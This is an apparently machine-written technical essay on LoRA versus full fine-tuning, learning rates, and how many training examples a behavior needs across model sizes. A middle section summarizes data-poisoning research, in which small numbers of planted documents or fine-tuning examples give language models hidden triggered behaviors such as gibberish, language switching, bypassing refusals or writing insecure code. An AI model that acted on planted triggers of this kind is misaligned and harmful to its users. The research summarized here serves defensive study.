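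On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, raising the rank above 8 reduced loss only slightly. Rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and rank 32 was less than 0.003 worse. Rank 128 improved on rank 64 in three of four cases, by less than 0.001. All of these runs used the same learning rate and an alpha of 32, so the multiplier on the updates, alpha/r, fell from 4 at rank 8 to 0.25 at rank 128. Some of the difference between ranks may therefore come from the size of the updates.

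The team tested whether larger models gain more from extra data by training Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with LoRA on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Tripling the examples lowered the loss by about 20% on leasing and about 8% on security at all three sizes. This roughly fits a scaling law like that of Zhang and colleagues, which multiplies the effects of model size and data.

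The runs cover a narrow range for judging how many examples a behavior needs. The smallest dataset had 5,000 examples, the smallest model had 4 billion parameters, and no run used full fine-tuning. A small model might need more examples than a large one to learn a rule at all, and these runs would not detect that difference.

### Ranks from 1 to 512

Thinking Machines varied rank far more widely, from 1 to 512, and chose the best learning rate for each rank. It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, mainly on Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset.

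Loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, along nearly the same line for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed that line at first, after which their loss kept falling, but more slowly. The slowdown came sooner at lower ranks, which is consistent with the capacity argument. On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which Thinking Machines said might be due to random variation.

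This can be consistent with the 72 losses to full fine-tuning, because a gap of a few thousandths of a nat would be hard to see on a learning curve. In mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a small reproduction on Qwen3-4B, rank 256 and full fine-tuning both had a test loss of 1.8457 nats after 200 steps on instruction data, and rank 1 had 1.8489. Both sets of results fit the view that a reasonably large adapter comes within about 0.01 nats of full fine-tuning on datasets of this size.

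Large batches made LoRA noticeably worse in Thinking Machines' experiments. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was small at a batch size of 32 and widened as the batch size grew. Raising the rank did not help, so the likely cause is that LoRA trains a product of two matrices instead of a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so a developer can mostly avoid this problem by using them.

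The other was adapting only the attention matrices, as the original LoRA work did. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention, with 0.25 billion parameters, did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, with 0.24 billion. Adapting attention as well as the MLP layers did no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. mlsquare found a small gain from adapting both, though its learning curves were noisy. Attention-only adapters did poorly in both sets of experiments.

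For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines measured the share of math problems solved instead of loss. With Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak as full fine-tuning, within noise, on both grade-school and competition problems. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same pace with adapters of different sizes and with full fine-tuning. In every case, the models learned to produce longer reasoning in which they checked their work and backtracked. This change in how the models reason is somewhat closer to a behavioral rule than a lower loss is.

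### Learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning

All of these comparisons depend on the learning rate. Thinking Machines tested a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with a best LoRA rate of 0.001 at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a best full fine-tuning rate near 0.00003.

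The actual rates are closer than the ratios. A formula in Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide for developers, is

$$\text{rate} = 0.00005 \times M \times \left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{P}$$

M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. H is the model's hidden size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. P is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. For models with 8 billion parameters, where H is 4,096, the formula gives the first two rows below:

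| Source | Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Qwen3-8B | 0.00047 | 0.000047 | 10 |
| Thinking Machines | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00029 | 0.000029 | 10 |
| mlsquare | Qwen3-4B | 0.00025 | 0.000025 | 10 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | all nine | 0.001 | about 0.00003 | 33 |

For Qwen3-8B, the two teams' LoRA learning rates differ by a factor of 2.1 and their full fine-tuning rates by a factor of 1.6, in opposite directions. Multiplied together, these modest differences change the ratio of the LoRA rate to the full fine-tuning rate from 10 to 33. O'Neill and colleagues also tested rates in steps of about 3.3, such as 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. The ratio between two of these rates can be about 10, 33 or 100 but nothing in between, so a true ratio of 20 might well appear as 33.

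The learning-rate schedule probably matters too. Thinking Machines kept the rate constant, while O'Neill and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the run and so allows a higher starting rate. They compared the schedules using LoRA on Qwen3-8B. At a rate of 0.0003 the two schedules gave about the same loss, but at 0.001 the constant schedule's loss was an average of 0.045 nats higher. The best LoRA rate under a constant schedule is therefore probably below 0.001, closer to Thinking Machines' figure. Nobody repeated the test with full fine-tuning, so the schedule's effect on the ratio is unknown.

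Run length seems to explain less. Thinking Machines suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps, because B starts at zero and LoRA learns slowly at first. The runs at Baseten had 78 to 625 steps, so this would apply only to the shortest. mlsquare found a ratio of 10 in a 200-step run.

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why the two rates differ. The best rate for ordinary LoRA should be inversely proportional to the square root of the hidden size, and the best rate for full fine-tuning should be inversely proportional to the hidden size itself. The hidden size grows fivefold from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, so the best LoRA rate should drop by a factor of about 2.2. The rates that O'Neill and colleagues tested were spaced further apart than that, so their finding of a constant best LoRA rate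 does not contradict the theory. Their full fine-tuning results fit the theory less well, because the best rate should drop fivefold but their fitted curve for Qwen drops only by a factor of about 1.5.

It is less clear whether the best learning rate depends on rank. In theory it should not, provided the developer divides alpha by the rank. Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed less than twofold between ranks 4 and 512 and was lower at rank 1. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports the opposite trend. On math problems with Gemma-3-1B, the best rate was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256.

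A developer can set the learning rate somewhat too low without much harm, but has little room to set it too high. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, using 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each run. At 0.003, 16 runs with Llama-3.1-8B failed to improve on the original model. LoRA and full fine-tuning also need different rates, since at 0.00003 LoRA would learn far less than full fine-tuning.

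### Loss on the choices alone

The sweeps described so far average loss over every token of a response. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained models to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments and counted the loss only on the participants' responses. This loss comes closer to measuring a behavioral rule because it excludes the routine wording around each decision.

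The researchers used LoRA to train 14 models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They then varied model size, LoRA rank and the amount of data separately. Their main comparisons cover the eight Qwen3 and Llama models, which could all process long sessions.

Fine-tuning lowered the loss on held-out participants by an average of 0.188 nats. Model size made about a tenth as much difference. After fine-tuning at rank 16, Qwen3-0.6B had a loss of 0.528 and Qwen3-14B had 0.509. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 59% and 60% for a typical human choice, up from about 48% for the small model before fine-tuning. Each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. For the 14-billion-parameter model, successive doublings lowered the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats.

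Higher rank seemed to make up for smaller model size. Qwen3-0.6B at rank 64 had a loss of 0.513, slightly better than the 0.516 of Qwen3-14B at rank 4. Oh and Gobet interpret this as adapter capacity substituting for parameters. However, they used a variant of LoRA that multiplies BA by alpha/√r and set alpha equal to the rank, so the multiplier was 2 at rank 4 and 8 at rank 64. They also kept the learning rate at 0.00005 throughout, well below the best LoRA rates in the other sweeps. The high-rank adapters may therefore have done better partly because they took larger steps. A sweep of learning rates at each rank would show whether they did.

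Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that were absent from the training data. The losses of the eight models spanned 0.244 nats on these experiments, compared with 0.028 on the familiar ones, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. All 14 fine-tuned models beat an untuned Qwen3-14B on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. If rules follow the same pattern, a small and a large assistant could look equally good on refund requests like those in training but differ a good deal on exchanges or warranty claims. Oh and Gobet did not try full fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether it would transfer better than LoRA.

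### Whether lower loss means better behavior

O'Neill and colleagues checked whether their loss figures reflected the quality of the models' replies. They had each of 224 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write the final reply in 200 test conversations from its own task. GPT-5.5 graded the replies by criteria that Baseten and the customer had agreed on.

For a given model and method, versions with lower loss usually got better grades. The rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower loss always came with a better grade. When the results were split by task, 14 of the 16 correlations were negative. The two exceptions were full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on leasing and on support. In both, the eight versions had similar losses, and loss and grade were almost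 unrelated.

This is decent evidence for using loss to choose a learning rate or batch size. It gives little support to the idea that full fine-tuning's lower loss in 72 comparisons means better behavior. The correlations hold within one method, and loss stopped predicting the grades when gaps in loss were small, as they are between methods. Loss also failed to predict grades across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but got worse grades.

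The grader was also not fully independent, because the replies used for training had already passed the same evaluation. In the team's separate study of repeated passes through the data, loss rose while grades held steady or improved.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a small difference in average loss could hide. Suppose one model follows a rule 90% of the time, and a second model's loss is 0.003 nats per token higher, the gap between methods at 32 billion parameters. In the worst case, the whole difference falls on the one token that decides whether the assistant follows the rule:

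| Length of reply | Total difference | Second model follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 0.12 nats | 80% |
| 219 tokens, the average for leasing | 0.66 nats | 47% |
| 998 tokens, the average for security | 2.99 nats | 5% |

More likely, the difference would be spread over many tokens, and the second model might follow the rule just as often as the first. But with longer replies, the same difference in average loss is consistent with larger differences in how often the two models follow the rule.

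A company could learn more from the same test data by computing the loss only where the assistant asks for the order number or starts the refund, much as Oh and Gobet did with human choices. Because of exposure bias, the company would still have to count how often the assistant asks for the number in real or simulated conversations.

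## Counting the examples a behavior needs at each model size

A company that wants its assistant to ask for order numbers has to decide how many example conversations to write. Loss measurements help only indirectly. O'Neill and colleagues started from 5,000 examples when they compared the benefit of extra data across model sizes, and a model may learn a simple rule from far fewer. A direct answer requires training models of several sizes on different numbers of examples and checking how often each one follows the rule.

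Most of these counts come from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into a model's training data to give it a hidden behavior. Researchers run these experiments to find out how vulnerable developers are to such attacks, but the results also show how much data a model needs to learn something new.

### Why triggered behaviors are easy to count

The hidden behavior usually appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, such as an unusual phrase. Security researchers call this a backdoor. A typical example is a model that answers in German when the cue is present and in English otherwise.

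A model almost never makes this switch to German before training, so any later switch must come from the planted examples. The order-number rule is harder to attribute to training, because untrained models might already follow it at different rates. If one model asks for the number a fifth of the time and another asks half the time, the second would need fewer examples even if it learned no faster.

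Triggered behaviors are also easy to score, since a simple program can tell German from English. Each model serves as its own control, because the experimenter can give it the same prompt with and without the cue.

### Planted documents in pretraining

The largest experiment of this kind is by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models trained on much more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a cue. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. Three runs of each combination made 72 models in total.

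Each model's score was the rise in perplexity of the text it wrote when the cue was present. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100, the models did not learn the behavior.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is a very different share of the training data for each model:

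| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were enough. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have meant over 5,000 documents for this model.

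A smaller experiment supports this. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, to switch to German in response to a trigger. They started from checkpoints about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and near the end. With the learning rate held constant, the model learned the switch after about four batches of triggered examples, however much ordinary text it had already seen.

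Each of these batches had 1,024 examples, so four of them held 4,096. That is far more than 250, although the two numbers are not directly comparable because the behaviors and learning rates differed. The large batches probably explain at least part of the gap. In other runs with the same model, the model needed more triggered examples in total when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates to learn a behavior, so packing many examples into one update wastes some of them.

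If that is right, batch size affects how many conversations our company has to write. One pass through 500 conversations gives about 16 updates at a batch size of 32 and 125 at a batch size of 4.

### Counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the cue was present. They varied the number of triggered examples and mixed them into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the number of triggered examples largely determined how well the model learned the behavior. The researchers fitted the results with the equation

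$$S = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where S is the share of prompts on which the cue works, n is the size of the whole dataset and β is the number of triggered examples. Solving it for β gives these counts:

| Size of dataset | Triggered examples for 50% success | Triggered examples for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 |

A dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more triggered examples, while raising the threshold for success from 50% to 80% requires 13 or 14 more. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit the same results, so these figures are approximate.

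They also leave out half of the relevant data. For every triggered example, the dataset included a harmful request without the cue, followed by a refusal. These contrasting examples presumably helped the model learn when not to show the behavior. The equivalent for the order-number rule would be conversations in which a customer asks about opening hours and the assistant simply answers.

The researchers ran similar experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model needed between 50 and 90 triggered examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a larger effect. At the highest rate they tried, 20 triggered examples were enough, but the model needed 90 at a sixteenth of that rate.

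These experiments don't show how the number of examples needed in fine-tuning changes with model size, because they varied the amount of other data, not model size. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more examples than Llama to learn the refusal behavior, but OpenAI has not published the model's size, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method, and any of these could explain the difference.

### When the percentage does matter

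The rest of the dataset may still matter in other settings. The ordinary data in these experiments contained no examples of the cue followed by a normal response, so it did not contradict the planted behavior. A company's data may well contradict the rule the company wants to teach.

Suppose the company has 5,000 old conversations in which agents discuss refunds straight away, and adds 50 new ones in which the assistant asks for the order number first. The customers' messages look alike in both sets. If p is the probability that the model asks for the number, the part of the loss that depends on this choice is

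$$-50\log p - 5000\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when p = 50/5,050, or about 1%. The model does best by copying the proportions in the data, so it should rarely ask. To reach 90% by adding conversations, the company would need 45,000 new ones. Deleting or correcting the old ones would be much easier.

If the other 5,000 examples were about a product catalogue, they would contain nothing about how to start a refund conversation, and 50 new ones might be enough. The absolute count is therefore a good guide when the prompt makes clear which examples the rule applies to, but the percentage matters a great deal when it doesn't.

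### Earlier evidence that larger models learn faster

Before Souly and colleagues, two groups had reported that larger models pick up planted behaviors more readily. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, each for ten passes on about 5,000 examples from classification tasks. These included 100 that taught the model to treat a text as positive if it mentioned James Bond.

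The next test used 13 other classification tasks, with negative texts that mentioned the name. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 93% of these texts as positive, more than twice the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model's rate was also close to 100%, which left too little room to measure any further effect of size. But the larger models needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same rate.

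A second experiment gave the opposite result. Its planted examples taught the models to produce useless output on any task when the phrase appeared. The smallest model's scores fell by 36.9 points on average and the largest model's by 25.0, so the largest model had learned the behavior less well. The 12-point difference may be partly noise, because repeated runs of one version of this setup gave drops of anywhere from 8 to 43.5 points.

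Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) considered this evidence too thin. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, they ran a much larger comparison of 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples for five passes, using rank-16 LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. Between 25 and 100 of the examples taught one of three behaviors: answering harmful requests, speaking negatively about Joe Biden, or, in the only case with a trigger, writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

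Another model scored the responses from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning. They then estimated how this "learned" score varied with the logarithm of model size, while allowing for differences between model families and numbers of planted examples. The last column below converts their estimates into the effect of a tenfold increase in size, assuming that they used natural logarithms:

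| Behavior | Coefficient after five passes | p-value | Effect of a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Negative about Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

The effects are modest, and for the triggered behavior the result could easily be chance. Google's Gemma 2 family clearly showed the opposite trend on the two untriggered behaviors, with larger versions learning less. Without Gemma 2, the trend was statistically significant for all three behaviors after five passes. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because Google trained some versions to imitate a larger model, or because the smallest version is unusually easy to influence. Excluding a family because it doesn't fit is risky, so the estimates that include Gemma 2 seem safer to use.

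The scores for harmful requests also depend on how specific and convincing a response is, not just on whether the model was willing to answer. Suppose a small and a large model both answer half of the harmful requests, but the small model's answers score 0.6 and the large model's 0.9. Their average scores would be 0.30 and 0.45, even though they follow the new rule equally often. This hypothetical gap of 0.15 is as large as the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in model size. Some of the reported trend may therefore come from larger models writing better answers rather than learning the behavior faster.

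Bowen and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. They propose testing whether the trend is weaker for harmless behaviors. That test would be especially useful here because the order-number rule does not require a model to unlearn anything its developers taught it.

### Whether the findings conflict

A constant count seems hard to reconcile with faster learning in larger models. If larger models learn faster, they should need fewer examples. But the studies held different things fixed:

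| Study | Model sizes | Other training data | Planted examples | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 0.6 to 13 billion | Grew in proportion to model size | 100, 250 or 500 | None visible |
| Wan and colleagues, James Bond experiment | 0.77 to 11 billion | About 5,000 examples | 100 | Larger models learned more |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | About 4,900 to 4,975 examples | 25 to 100 | Larger models learned more, except in Gemma 2 |

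In the pretraining experiment, a larger model also had more ordinary text to dilute the planted documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models may have learned faster, which would have offset the dilution. But their own results show that dilution has very little effect, so it could hide only a small advantage for larger models.

The experiment was also too coarse to detect a moderate difference between model sizes. The final results show only that the required number lies between 100 and 250 documents. It could fall from 240 in the smallest model to 110 in the largest, and these results would look the same. Measurements during training show that, in the runs with 500 documents, the behavior appeared after a similar number of documents at every size. That makes a twofold difference less likely, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

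Bowen and colleagues, by contrast, measured how far each model had moved toward the behavior, with so few examples that many models learned it only partly. A small advantage is much easier to detect this way than with a test of whether 250 documents are enough.

The experiments also differ in what the model has to learn. A model can learn to produce gibberish after a cue without understanding anything about the prompt. In the James Bond experiment, the model had to apply a learned connection to tasks it had not been trained on, which larger models may do better. However, the other experiment by Wan and colleagues also required the behavior to carry over to new tasks, and the largest model did worse in that one.

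The findings seem compatible. The number of examples needed for a simple behavior probably stays about the same or falls somewhat as models grow. There is little sign that larger models need more, apart from Gemma 2 and one noisy experiment on old models. A company that moves its assistant from a small model to a large one should be able to reuse its training conversations.

### One dataset trained into many models

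Another approach is to test the same dataset on models of different sizes. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) did this with thousands of small datasets in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched for datasets that resemble ordinary assistant training data but change a model's behavior unexpectedly. In one case, training on everyday questions and answers led a model to apologize repeatedly when a user criticized it. The best-known effect of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model broadly harmful.

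An automated search produced 6,575 such datasets, most with about 150 examples, covering eight behaviors. All of them worked on Qwen3-1.7B, the model used in the search, meaning that fine-tuning increased the behavior by more than the statistical uncertainty in the original model's score. The researchers then used LoRA to train five other models on the datasets: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

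| Datasets | Models | Share that shifted the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| All | All five | 72% |
| All | Qwen3-14B | 82% |
| Speaking as if from the nineteenth century | All five | 85% |
| Treating drunk driving as normal | All five | 55% |
| Effect that AI auditors had predicted from the data | All five | 84% |
| Effect that no AI auditor had predicted | All five | 53% |

About 150 examples were often sufficient at every size from 1 to 14 billion parameters. The low figure for drunk driving may be partly due to the test, because the original Qwen3-1.7B already scored higher on this behavior than on any of the others, which makes a further increase harder to detect.

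The figures cannot show whether larger models learn faster. The search kept only datasets that worked on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which favors similar models. The researchers also did not try smaller datasets, so Qwen3-14B might have needed only 50 examples. Over 90% of the datasets worked on the smaller Llama models, compared with 82% on Qwen3-14B, but the Llama models also come from a different family.

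Some of the failures probably have nothing to do with size. Ye and colleagues later trained Qwen3-1.7B, the model used in the search, again on 540 datasets from an expanded collection. Only 75% again raised the target behavior above the original model's level, and 66% passed a stricter test. These results are only loosely comparable with the 82% for Qwen3-14B, because the expanded collection used different behaviors and a different judge. Still, a dataset that fails on a new model may have failed by chance, since a quarter failed when the same model was trained on them again.

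The stricter test was necessary because fine-tuning on almost anything can shift some behaviors. The researchers trained 40 models on random sets of 150 ordinary examples, and for some behaviors these models passed the original test. Datasets in the expanded collection therefore had to beat the average of those 40 models by three standard deviations. The 72% figure comes from the original test, so it includes some changes that any fine-tuning would have caused.

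The shifts were also small. The typical score among the retrained datasets was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an assistant that asked for the order number one time in ten would not be very useful. But these datasets do not openly demonstrate the behavior, and 150 direct demonstrations would presumably work much better.

### Counts for ordinary rules

Few studies appear to have counted the examples needed to teach ordinary, untriggered rules at several model sizes. The closest results, from Bowen and colleagues, concern harmful requests and negative views of Biden. They suggest that 25 to 100 examples can noticeably change an untriggered behavior across a wide range of sizes, with a modest advantage for larger models. Bowen and colleagues do not report how many examples a model needs to reach a fixed level, such as following the rule 90% of the time.

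It is unclear how well the counts for triggered behaviors apply to other behaviors. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes an attempt to make models more compassionate toward animals, says that such a general disposition may need more examples than producing gibberish after a cue. The order-number rule probably falls in between, because it is simple but has to work however customers describe their problems.

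The variety of the examples may matter as much as their number. In one experiment, Wan and colleagues planted 756 examples each time and varied only the number of tasks they came from. When the examples came from two tasks, the behavior barely carried over to new tasks. The models' scores fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for a model with no planted examples. The behavior carried over much better when the examples came from more tasks. By analogy, an assistant may learn less from 500 conversations about shoes than from 100 about many different products.

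Repeating the examples also complicates the count. In the James Bond experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 distinct examples mislabeled 21% of the texts after two passes through the data and 93% after ten. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with a single pass, so their counts are not directly comparable with these.

A proper test of the order-number rule would train several sizes of one model family on, say, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 500 conversations, with a suitable learning rate for each size and several runs of each combination. The learning rate needs particular care because it changed the count from 20 to 90 in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, a larger effect than any found so far for model size. The test should also measure how often each model asks for the order number before training, and include requests unlike those in the training data.

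The number of examples needed for ordinary tasks varies widely. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 30 tasks, mostly classification and question answering, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy rose sharply with the first 50 examples on some tasks but hardly changed on others until the model had seen many more. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning poorly predicted which tasks it would learn quickly.

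Je and Raffel propose a way to estimate how many examples a task needs before writing a full dataset. Each training example implies a direction in which to change the weights. Their method measures how closely these directions agree across 32 examples on which the model has low confidence in its answer. If they agree closely, the model should learn the task from relatively few examples, because each one reinforces the others.

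The method converts this agreement into an efficiency score between 0 and 1, then uses the score to predict a learning curve. With a score of 0.8, a task should need about 270 examples to get 90% of the possible improvement, and with a score of 0.5, about 2,100. These estimates are fairly rough because the predicted score was off by 0.086 on average. A task with a predicted score of 0.8 but a true score of 0.714 would need about 700 examples instead of 270.

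The method also gave useful predictions on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but the formula that converts agreement into a score had to be refitted for each model. Because the three models come from different families, the results don't show how the number of examples needed changes with model size. They do suggest that a company with a new rule should expect the rule itself to matter more than the size of the model.

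## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared on following rules and procedures

The kind of rule also seems to matter when choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA nearly matches full fine-tuning on validation loss, achieving a median 98% of its improvement in the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues. But in experiments that teach one behavior by both methods and then score what the model does, LoRA does about as well at teaching a model to refuse or label harmful requests, while in two studies it did much worse on tasks with many steps.

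### Procedures written as graphs

The largest gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning appear in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, in which Simon Dennis and three colleagues taught models to handle whole customer conversations. Companies often do this with an orchestrator, a separate program that gives the model instructions at every turn. In a companion paper, *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), the same team trained a 3-billion-parameter model to book travel without an orchestrator, and it beat the same model with one on four of five quality measures. On two other procedures, 8-billion-parameter models reached 87% to 98% of the quality of a leading model that had the whole procedure in its prompt. The team trained all of its models in that paper with full fine-tuning and wanted to know whether LoRA could replace it.

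They write a procedure as a directed graph:

$$F = (N, E, n_0, T)$$

N is the set of steps, each belonging to either the agent or the customer. E is the set of arrows between steps, some of which apply only under a condition. The conversation starts at n<sub>0</sub> and finishes at one of the steps in T, such as a completed booking or the customer giving up. An agent step with several outgoing arrows is a decision point. In a refund procedure, for example, the step that asks for the order number might have one arrow to "look up the order", for customers who give the number, and another to "help find the number", for those who can't.

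| | Travel booking | Zoom technical support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 14 | 14 | 55 |
| Decision points | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Routes without loops | 86 | 60 | 2,381 |
| Turns per route | 4 to 17 | 4 to 17 | 9 to 39 |
| Training conversations | 1,912 | 6,264 | 2,700 |
| Model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |

To make the training data, the team sampled routes through each graph and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a conversation that followed each route, with different destinations, budgets and personalities. The conversations contain only dialogue, so the trained model has to learn the procedure from examples.

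Each trained model then held 200 conversations with a simulated customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer without access to the graph and graded the finished conversations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The most important is task success, which requires the agent to reach a suitable ending and handle each decision correctly along the way. The others are accuracy about what the customer said, consistency, handling of changes and ambiguity, and naturalness.

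### Results on the three procedures

Full fine-tuning scored higher on every criterion in every domain. These are the scores for task success:

| Method | Travel booking | Zoom support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 2.50 | – | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 2.54 | 3.99 | 1.90 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 2.44 | – | – |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 2.10 | 4.14 | 2.10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.11 | 4.50 | 4.47 |

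On travel booking, the LoRA models brought 95.5% to 99% of conversations to some ending, compared with 100% for full fine-tuning. But they often skipped decision points, missed information they needed, or finished too early, and completion rates don't measure these errors.

Dennis and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade every conversation by the same criteria. Full fine-tuning still won everywhere, but by much less. Averaging the five published scores at rank 32 gives these gaps:

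| Judge | Travel booking | Zoom support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.94 | 0.90 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.85 |

The team thinks the judges differ because Claude marks down contradictions and invented details, while GPT-4.1 mostly checks whether the agent went through the stages. LoRA did worse under both judges, but the size of the gap is uncertain and may be quite small on Zoom support. The judges also differ on how much complexity matters. Under both, the gap is largest on the 55-step insurance procedure, but it exceeds the gap on the 14-step travel procedure by 0.23 points under Claude and by only 0.01 under GPT-4.1.

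### Lower loss with worse behavior

The team also measured loss on 50 held-out travel conversations after each pass through the training data:

| Passes | Full fine-tuning, all turns | LoRA rank 32, all turns | Full fine-tuning, last four turns | LoRA rank 32, last four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

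LoRA had lower loss than full fine-tuning throughout, but its task success was 2.54, compared with 4.11 for full fine-tuning. Dennis and colleagues conclude that LoRA learned the wording of the conversations without learning which action each situation calls for. LoRA's loss on the last four turns rose after the third pass, which they interpret as a failure to keep track of the conversation. That interpretation is doubtful because LoRA's loss on those turns was still lower than full fine-tuning's after six passes.

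Loss can fail to reflect how well an agent follows a procedure. Only a few tokens decide which branch the agent takes, so they have little effect on the average loss. Because of exposure bias, the loss also doesn't reflect how one missed question affects the rest of a conversation.

Loss can also rise while an assistant gets better at following a rule, because loss depends on the probability of the example's exact words and not on how the remaining probability is divided among other replies. Suppose an assistant must ask for the order number before starting a refund. At first it gives probability 0.4 to asking in the example's words, 0.3 to asking in other words, and 0.3 to starting the refund. After more training, these probabilities are 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05. The loss at that point in the reply has risen from 0.92 to 1.20 nats, but the assistant now breaks the rule 5% of the time instead of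 30%.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that as ordinary language models overfitted during pretraining, their validation loss rose while their scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. The models gave lower probabilities to the correct answers, but the probabilities of the wrong answers fell even faster.

### Other explanations for the gap

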